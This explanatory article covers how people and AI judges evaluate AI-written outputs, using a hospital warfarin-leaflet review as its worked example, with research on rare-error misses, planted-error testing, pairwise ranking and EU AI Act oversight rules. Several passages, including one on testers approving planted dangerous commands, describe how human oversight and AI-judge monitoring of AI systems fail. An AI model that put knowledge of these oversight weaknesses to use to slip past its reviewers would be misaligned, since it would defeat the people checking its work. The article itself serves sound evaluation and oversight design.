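As models improve, reviewers will increasingly read work that is nearly all good. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in baggage screening and cancer detection. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss many more targets when they are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

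Suppose an AI writes 1,000 leaflets and ten of them contain a dangerous error. On average, a reviewer who misses 7% of errors would let through fewer than one of the ten, while one who misses 30% would let through three.

Particular kinds of fault may be rarer still. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A leaflet can go wrong in dozens of ways, and many of them may be that rare.

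Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People still told targets from other items about equally well, but they needed more evidence to call something a target.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the editor's suspicion of each leaflet can be scored. Scores average 0 for good leaflets and 3 for faulty ones, and within each group they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The editor rejects every leaflet that scores above a threshold.

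| Threshold | Faulty leaflets missed | Good leaflets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |

The editor is equally perceptive in both rows, and the miss rates are close to those in the 2005 experiment. With ten faulty leaflets in 1,000, the higher threshold avoids about 60 wrong rejections and lets through about 2.4 more faulty leaflets. It therefore reduces total mistakes. But it is worth adopting only if missing a faulty leaflet does less than 25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and with warfarin the harm from a missed error could be far greater than that.

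An evaluator's willingness to reject polished work depends largely on where they set this threshold. It's a separate skill from seeing the fault, and expertise doesn't seem to protect that willingness. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists or airport security officers).

The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Most of this research also used images, so the findings may not apply to reading a leaflet. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, which is consistent with the effect, but nobody measured whether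 they would have rejected more if such commands had been common.

Attention also matters. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly when their minds wander. This may be compatible with the idea of a higher threshold. An editor who isn't concentrating will probably approve the leaflet, so lapses of attention would also increase misses without increasing wrong rejections. Minds wander in every field, so the ability to stay attentive is probably useful in all of them.

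Adding reviewers can increase the number of faults missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Majority voting amplifies whatever most reviewers do, so if each reviewer independently misses 60% of faults, a majority vote of seven will miss 71%.

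### Testing evaluators with planted errors

Planting known errors is the most direct way to test an evaluator. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of medical trials and sent the reports to 607 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6 of the nine.

A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because an evaluator who flags everything catches every error. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors overall and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, so they were doing better than guessing. The errors should also vary in difficulty. Fan and Chang ran a pilot before their main study and aimed for errors that 20% to 80% of the pilot participants would catch.

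Twelve errors are enough to compare groups of students but not to rank individuals. Someone who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch from three to nine of twelve. A hundred errors would give a margin of about ten percentage points either way, but if only 1% of outputs contained an error, the evaluator would have to read about 10,000 outputs to see that many. A tester could save time by putting errors in half the outputs, but the evaluator would probably do better on that test than at work, where errors are rare. One compromise is to slip occasional errors into ordinary work and add up the results over many months.

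Planted errors also test only for faults the tester thought of. If models start making a new kind of mistake, an evaluator's score on last year's test may be misleading.

### Repeated items and later outcomes

Repeated items test consistency without an answer key. The hospital could give the editor some of the same leaflets again several weeks later, in a different order. If the two sets of scores correlate at $r$, and the editor's random errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation $\rho$ between the scores and true quality can't exceed $\sqrt{r}$. If $r$ is 0.5, $\rho$ is at most 0.71. This limits how much the editor can gain from having more candidates.

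A consistency test can reveal a poor evaluator, but passing it doesn't show that someone is a good one, because an editor who always prefers the longest leaflet would be perfectly consistent. The result will also look better than it should if the editor remembers the earlier scores.

Comparing an evaluator's verdicts with what happened later is more informative, especially for taste, where nobody can plant an error. The hospital could check whether patients understood the leaflets the editor rated highly. This takes time, and the hospital usually has outcomes only for the leaflets it printed. If all of those were rated highly, the scores may vary too little to show whether they predict anything.

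### The MATS test of research taste

A work sample tests people on a small version of the job. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship in AI safety, used one to test research taste. The fellowship counts knowing when to stop or change a line of research as part of taste, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

Many of the mentors' research streams in MATS's summer 2026 programme gave applicants a work test that asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares those rankings with the test scores of 393 applicants.

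| Grade on the taste test | Applicants | Share ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

The taste test modestly predicted which applicants mentors ranked. In pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher test score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A composite score for research, technical and soft skills did about equally well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, so together they should predict better than either alone. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the taste test to the composite raised its accuracy on these pairs from 62% to 67%, but the margin of error is wide enough to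 include no improvement.

Applicants who took the test also had higher composite scores than those who didn't, so the result may not apply to all applicants. MATS says that mentors "looked past the score" of applicants it had flagged for misusing AI, which implies that mentors could see the scores. If so, the scores may have influenced the rankings they were supposed to predict.

The flagged applicants scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. An applicant can apparently do very well on a written test of taste by having an AI answer it, so testers need to supervise the test.

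A mentor's ranking is also only a prediction of who will do good research. MATS has no performance data yet for the people who took the taste test, but its results from a coding test are a reason for caution. In three cohorts, coding scores predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later evaluations of their work (MATS (2026)). This may be partly because most of the people admitted had good coding scores, which left little variation to study. The evaluations were also imperfect, since mentors seem to have given each fellow similar marks for everything from technical skill to commitment.

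### What training improves and where gains fade

When professional fact-checkers doubt a website, they leave it and look up what others say about its author or publisher. Other people can learn this habit, which researchers call *lateral reading*. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 studies of training in how to assess sources. On average, training improved results by 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest average effect (0.55). Effects varied so much between studies that a new course could plausibly have a small negative effect or a large positive one.

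Training improved how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29). An editor might therefore learn to look up every study cited in a leaflet but still have trouble deciding which to trust.

The advantage may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two short interventions, one of them on lateral reading, with 2,666 adults in Germany. Both intervention groups became slightly better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy information. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between these groups and the control group. The control group had also improved by then, so this doesn't show that people forgot what they had learned.

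Training has worked less well in peer review. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that training and mentoring schemes have had little effect and that reviewers' performance declined with time. It suggests that people may start learning too late in their careers. Fan and Chang's students improved after evaluating four drafts, but they took the test immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the gain lasted. On average, 28% of the students' requests to the AI asked it to make the judgement for them, so people assigned to evaluate may not practise judging for themselves.

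Feedback on past choices can make people's judgment worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned the result of every decision. Nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been no target, which probably strengthened their habit of answering "no target". An editor who gets feedback only on ordinary, nearly faultless leaflets might likewise learn to approve everything.

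Epping and colleagues tested a remedy with 290 users of a platform where people compete to label medical images. Users got immediate feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in that third from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, where the share stayed at 20%, but raised more false alarms. In earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback also helped people find rare targets but increased false alarms. Working in pairs and slowing down didn't help.

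Some of the users in Epping and colleagues' experiment gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A common calibration exercise scores such answers by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the fault is there and 0 if it isn't. Under this rule, an editor gets the lowest average penalty by reporting an honest estimate. If a leaflet has a 20% chance of being faulty, for example, an editor who says 20% gets an average penalty of 0.16, while one who says 0% gets 0.20 and one who says 50% gets 0.25.

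A computer can also correct the probabilities afterwards, using the images with known answers. In the groups whose feedback contained 20% cancerous cells, averaging nine people's corrected answers and then correcting the average gave a miss rate of about 9%, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes. But correcting only each person's answers raised individual miss rates from 35–40% to about 60%. The lower miss rate came from correcting the group's average, so it isn't evidence that anyone had learned to be better calibrated.

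### Which skills need subject knowledge or coding

Subject knowledge matters most for noticing omissions. It also determines whether an evaluator's written standard covers the right things and whether their reasons for rejecting an output are sound. Fendt and colleagues cite research in which readers who knew more about a topic found it easier to identify bias and false information.

Coding ability matters when the output is a program, or when the evaluator has to rerun an analysis to check its result. Someone who can't code could still see that a hospital web page is confusing, but probably not that it exposes the patient list. For other work, coding ability seems a poor stand-in for judgement.

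Attention, willingness to reject, and the habits of setting a standard and giving reasons depend much less on the subject. Knowing how models fail and being well calibrated are in between, because an evaluator can bring both to a new field but needs to test them there. A careful editor with no medical training could look up a leaflet's references and reject any draft that lacks a required warning, but would need a pharmacist to list the required warnings.

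## How to run an evaluation of many outputs

A hospital has 24 drafts of a leaflet for patients starting warfarin, six from each of four models. Two reviewers, an editor and a pharmacist, have six hours each to choose one. The table shows one way to spend those twelve hours. All figures for this hospital are illustrative.

| Step | Leaflets left | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria and disqualifying faults | 24 | 2 |
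| Remove near-copies | 20 | 0.5 |
| Filter with an AI judge | 12 | 0.5 |
| Read for disqualifying faults | 7 | 4 |
| Check the most important claims against sources | 4 | 2.5 |
| Compare in pairs, along with the current leaflet | 5, ranked | 1 |
| Discuss, choose and record the reasons | 1 | 1.5 |

This order mainly saves time. Comparing all 24 drafts in pairs would take each reviewer nearly 14 hours (276 comparisons at three minutes each), so quick checks that reject many drafts come first. Another reason to judge taste last is that a reviewer who already loves a draft may read its warnings less critically.

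### Preparing the drafts

The editor and the pharmacist write down what would disqualify a leaflet before they open any of the drafts. If they read first, they might define a good leaflet as whatever the most polished draft contains. They agree to reject a draft if it:

- doesn't tell patients to ask before taking other medicines, including ibuprofen
- doesn't describe the signs of serious bleeding and what to do about them
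- gives the wrong instructions for a missed dose
- doesn't mention regular blood tests.

They also list eight facts to check and agree on the style they want.

A criterion is only useful if two people apply it the same way. *Your Job Just Moved From Making the Thing to Judging the Thing*, a short trade article by Scott, reports that Adam Elman of the design consultancy NN/g sorts outputs by type and gives each type its own rule. An open-ended answer, for example, passes if it fully answers the question and adds no more than one or two very relevant facts. "Gives good safety advice" is too vague for the hospital's list, while "says what to do after a missed dose" is specific enough. The reviewers can test their list by separately applying it to an old leaflet.

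The reviewers' list of faults will probably be incomplete. On the eighth draft, for example, the pharmacist may find advice to stop taking warfarin before a dental appointment. The reviewers can add this fault to the list, but they then have to recheck the drafts they have already read.

A colleague who isn't reviewing gives each draft a random code and puts them all in the same format, since knowing the source can change people's ratings. In *Can Large Language Models Draft Safe, Reliable Patient Leaflets*, Suleman, Massraf and Licenik (2025) removed emojis and references from seven AI-written leaflets on driving after a stroke and one from the Stroke Association, a British charity, and converted them all to plain text. They accept that this may have distorted scores that depend on layout. At the hospital, the colleague should keep the references in a separate file for the pharmacist, and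 the reviewers can judge the layout once they have chosen a winner.

Software then flags drafts with nearly the same wording, and the editor removes four. Near-copies waste reading time, and they can split the vote if each reviewer names a single favourite. But the editor should read the sentences that differ, because similarity software rates "take" and "do not take" as almost identical.

Next, an AI judge from a fifth company checks the remaining 20 drafts for each disqualifying fault and scores each draft on how serious its faults seem. The hospital sets the threshold so that 38 of the 40 drafts its reviewers accepted in earlier projects would have passed. At that threshold, the judge rejects eight of the 20 new drafts. Because 40 drafts is a small sample, the judge could be rejecting almost 15% of good drafts. The new drafts may also differ from the old ones, so it is worth having the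 editor glance at a couple of the rejected drafts.

A hospital without those 40 drafts should probably skip the filter. Reading 40 leaflets at ten minutes each would take nearly seven hours, and the filter saves the two reviewers only two hours and 40 minutes.

### Applying safety as a veto

Both reviewers now read the remaining 12 drafts separately, looking only for disqualifying faults. Either can object to a draft, and a confirmed objection is final. *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models* used a similar rule to check health information that a model had simplified. Two people in non-clinical roles compared each text with the original, and if either reported an error, a physician decided.

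The reviewers need to confirm objections because false alarms add up. Suppose each of the two reviewers wrongly reports each of the four faults in 5% of good drafts. Only 66% of good drafts would then get past both reviewers without a false alarm, so the hospital would reject about a third of them if every objection were final.

Five drafts have confirmed faults, so the pharmacist checks the same eight facts in each of the remaining seven. That makes 56 claims, but the pharmacist has to look up the right answer only eight times. The NHS's *How can I use generative AI tools to create patient information leaflets?* tells staff to check AI-written leaflets against the source documents and with subject experts.

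Details that appear in only one draft need their own check. In Suleman and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's leaflet referred to an official driving form that doesn't exist. Searching for the form would have quickly revealed the mistake, but a reader who judged only whether the leaflet sounded right could easily have missed it. The pharmacist finds serious errors in three of the seven drafts, so four go on to the last stage.

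### Why safety and truth shouldn't be averaged with taste

The hospital could instead score each draft for safety, truth and style and add up the scores. Suleman and colleagues did something similar with their eight leaflets, combining readability, reliability, misinformation and other measures into one weighted score. Microsoft Copilot's leaflet came third with 66.4%, although the researchers found a major omission in it. Among other things, it left out the driving rule for people who have had several mini-strokes. One of the two ChatGPT leaflets came sixth with 51.7%, although the researchers found no misinformation in it.

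The researchers meant their weights to favour safety, but their four readability formulas together counted for twice as much as misinformation. In the published scores, Copilot's leaflet gained about 25 percentage points over ChatGPT's for readability and lost only 7 for misinformation. The weight on misinformation would have had to more than triple to reverse their order.

An average score lets clear writing make up for a missing rule, but a leaflet's friendly tone doesn't help a patient who bleeds after taking ibuprofen. Good writing may even increase the harm if it makes more patients trust the leaflet. A threshold prevents this trade-off. If the researchers had rejected every leaflet with a major omission, they would have dropped Copilot's and Perplexity's before comparing anyone's prose. Little is lost by rejecting drafts when there are many to choose from.

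The rule is too strict when a fault is easy to fix. If the best-written draft gives the wrong name for the blood test, the editor can correct it in a minute and ask the pharmacist to check the new sentence. A draft with several serious faults is less worth repairing, because it probably has others that nobody has found.

Thresholds also work badly when the measure is only a rough proxy. America's National Institutes of Health recommends writing medical information at a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 or 12). *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found only three results that reached that level. A hospital that required it would reject nearly every AI draft.

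A better readability score doesn't guarantee that patients will understand more. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* reviewed studies in which models rewrote existing materials. GPT-4 improved the readability scores in all nine cases, but experts found the results understandable in only three of the six cases where they judged this.

Sometimes every option carries some risk. A leaflet that lists every rare interaction may be so long that patients miss the warning about ibuprofen, so a rule against any omission could make patients less safe. Printing nothing may leave them with an outdated leaflet. The reviewers then have to estimate which option would do the least harm overall, without letting good style make up for harm.

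### Comparing the remaining leaflets in pairs

The hospital's current leaflet is now added to the four remaining drafts so that the reviewers can tell whether any draft improves on it. In Suleman and colleagues' study, none of the AI leaflets scored higher than the Stroke Association's. The editor and the pharmacist each work alone to compare all ten pairs, with the leaflets in random order.

Side-by-side choices can show preferences that scores don't show. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, experts on eye disease compared patient materials from three models side by side, in random order. They chose ChatGPT's as the version they would give to patients 82% of the time, even though the three models' average completeness scores did not differ significantly. The fault they noted most often in the simpler versions was missing information on long-term monitoring.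 The version people prefer can therefore still be incomplete, which is another reason to check for omissions first.

If both reviewers compare every pair, they can rank the leaflets by counting wins. They need a statistical model when some pairs are missing or when some leaflets appear in more comparisons than others. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each leaflet $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$. The probability that someone prefers leaflet $i$ to leaflet $j$ is

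$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Suppose the hospital also asks patients in a waiting room to compare leaflets, but each has time to read only two. Twelve compare draft A with the current leaflet, B, and eight prefer A. Another twelve compare B with draft C, and eight prefer B. Nobody compares A with C.

Two thirds of the first group preferred A to B, so A's strength is twice B's. By the same reasoning, B's strength is twice C's. Only the ratios matter, so we can set C's strength to 1, which makes B's 2 and A's 4. The ranking is A, B, C, and the model predicts that 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of patients would prefer A to C. With more leaflets, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers use the same formula to train reward models on people's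 preferences.

The 80% is a rough estimate. If patients liked A and B equally, at least eight of twelve would still choose A about one time in five. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that the strengths can be unstable when there are few comparisons, and that the basic model doesn't include a way to choose the next pair to compare. A hospital that needs only one winner should probably use any extra comparisons on the leaders.

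The comparisons also have to link all the leaflets. If patients compared only A with B and C with D, the results wouldn't show how A compares with C. The basic model also has trouble with a leaflet that wins every comparison, because its estimated strength is infinite. Ties are easier to handle. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) counts each tie as one win for each side. It used 13,952 comparisons to rank 1,271 written arguments, only about 11 per argument.

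The model can't represent circular preferences. For example, most patients might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is friendlier. Fang and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where no set of strengths can reproduce the results. A hospital that finds such a circle should decide which of those qualities matters most, which for a leaflet about a dangerous drug is probably clarity.

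### Discussing, recording and following up

The reviewers exchange verdicts only after both have finished. If each notices 60% of dangerous faults and their misses are independent, together they will notice 84%. But if the pharmacist already knows that the editor approved a draft, the pharmacist is more likely to miss the faults the editor missed.

Discussion is most useful for questions of fact, where one reviewer may have overlooked a sentence. A reviewer should withdraw a safety objection only because of evidence, such as finding the missing warning on the second page, not because a colleague is more senior. Reviewers don't have to agree on taste, and the researchers who discussed proposals for TASTE didn't agree more overall afterwards. The editor and the pharmacist disagree on three of the ten pairs, so they discuss only those. They keep both their original and revised choices so they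 can check later whether discussion helped.

For each rejected draft, the editor records either the faulty sentence and a source that contradicts it, or the missing warning. For the winner, the editor records why it beat the runner-up. Scott also passes on Gale Robins's advice to write down the reasoning behind a decision at the time, then review what the prediction got wrong once the outcome is known. For example, the editor might predict that 90% of patients will know what to do after missing a dose. If a nurse asks 30 patients three months later and only 18 know, the leaflet needs rewriting and the editor was overconfident.

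Li and colleagues found that AI-written materials were generally easy to understand but often didn't make clear what patients should do. They also noted that evaluations rely mostly on experts and seldom involve patients. The nurse should therefore ask patients what they would do in a given situation, which is more informative than asking whether they liked the leaflet.

Even a good leaflet goes out of date. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, prints a number and a review date on each resource, and updates or removes content that is no longer current (*Safe and reliable health information*).

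### When to stop or reject everything

The reviewers should decide in advance when to stop. More drafts would add little, since going from 24 to 48 raises the winner's expected quality by less than 0.3 standard deviations, even with a perfect judge. If time runs short, they can read a random sample of the remaining drafts properly instead of skimming them all.

Reviewers can safely stop comparing once no other leaflet can catch up with the leader. Stopping as soon as one leaflet has a small lead is less reliable. If the hospital keeps asking patients to choose between two equally good leaflets until one is three votes ahead, it will always get a winner, after nine votes on average.

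Pairwise comparison produces a winner even when every draft is dangerous, so reviewers must be able to reject them all. This could well happen with drafts about medicines. One study in Li and colleagues' review examined leaflets for eight common drugs and advised against using ChatGPT for medication education because its accuracy was inconsistent. The models in the review are older than today's, so current drafts may be better.

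If each draft had an independent 20% chance of passing, all 24 would fail only about 0.5% of the time. If all 24 do fail, the failures therefore probably have a shared cause. The request may have left out something important, the models may all make the same mistake, or a criterion may be too strict. The hospital can change the request and generate new drafts, repair the best draft, or keep its current leaflet. A reviewer who has to deliver a leaflet by Friday will find it harder to choose any of these, so the deadline should allow for the possibility that every draft fails.

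Rotation helps with fatigue and drifting standards. The editor can read the drafts from first to last and the pharmacist from last to first, so they tire on different drafts. Over several projects, the hospital can replace one reviewer at a time, since replacing both at once would lose their shared understanding of the criteria. The hospital can also occasionally hide a draft with a planted error in the pile. Someone who had no part in choosing the winning draft should read it before the hospital prints it.

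### When an AI judge saves human labels

Suppose the hospital later uses AI to write thousands of short answers to patients' questions and wants to know what share are correct. In a direct audit, people label a random sample as right or wrong. The hospital could instead have an AI judge mark every answer and use human labels only to measure the judge's mistakes.

Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $a$ its false acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share $q = s\theta + a(1-\theta)$ of all answers, so

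$$\theta = \frac{q - a}{s - a}$$

If the judge accepts 86% of all answers, 95% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, then 80% of the answers are correct (0.36/0.45). But people can only estimate $s$ and $a$ from a sample, and dividing by a small difference magnifies any error in those estimates. People can learn almost nothing from the judge's verdicts if it accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.

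Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out how many human labels a direct audit needs for each label that the judge needs, at the same precision:

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-a)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{a(1-a)}\right]^2}$$

Using the judge reduces the number of labels needed only if $\eta$ is above 1. The table compares two hypothetical judges when 80% of answers are correct and a direct audit would need 200 labels.

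| | Lenient judge | Discerning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are right | 86% | 94% |
| Human labels needed | 465 | 95 |

The lenient judge is right 86% of the time but more than doubles the human work.

Choi and colleagues found that this is common. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Only six of the 56 pairings saved human labels, even though the judges were generally accurate, because several accepted many wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers. But GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

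The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. It was right 89% of the time and needed about 31% fewer labels. None of the 56 pairings saved labels on MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images.

Real savings would probably be smaller still. The formula assumes that the judge can mark unlimited answers for free and that people need no extra work to find the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for testing the judge. Choi and colleagues also used only multiple-choice questions with known answers, so their results may not apply to patients' questions.

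A single score for a judge can hide the same weakness. Scott reports that Elman trusts an AI judge once its F1 score against human ratings reaches 0.8. The F1 score combines the share of accepted outputs that are good with the share of good outputs that the judge accepts. If two thirds of the outputs are good, a judge that accepts everything scores exactly 0.8. The hospital should therefore also ask for the false acceptance rate.

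A lenient judge can still be a useful filter if reviewers read what it passes, because they don't need to know exactly how often it is wrong. Estimating the share of correct answers is harder.

The hospital could make a direct audit slightly more accurate by grouping answers by the model's stated confidence and sampling each group in proportion to its size. This works even if the model is overconfident. Choi and colleagues simulated it with 200 labels on GPT-5.5's answers, and the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points, compared with roughly 2.8 for a simple random sample. When every group got the same number of labels instead, the error rose to 4.6 points because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

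### Who answers for the choice

The NHS guidance says a hospital trust needs to own the content of its leaflets. One named person at the hospital should make the final decision and have the authority to reject every draft. Each check also needs a named reviewer, because otherwise two reviewers can each assume that the other looked up the missed-dose instructions.

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, including public health, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. They don't have to label it if someone with relevant knowledge has examined its substance (a spell-check doesn't count) and a person or organisation has legal responsibility for publishing it. A hospital in the EU could keep the pharmacist's notes as evidence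 of such a review.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A tool for drafting leaflets probably isn't one of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

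- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

When a system remotely identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

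Article 14 does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Delays in preparing technical standards were one reason for the new dates.

From the same dates, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That addresses a weakness in Article 14, since being allowed to override a system doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge or standing to do it. But neither article sets a minimum time for each decision. Being aware of over-reliance may not prevent it. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the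 dangerous commands they saw. To check whether oversight is real, an inspector could ask how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they reject one, and how many planted errors they catch.
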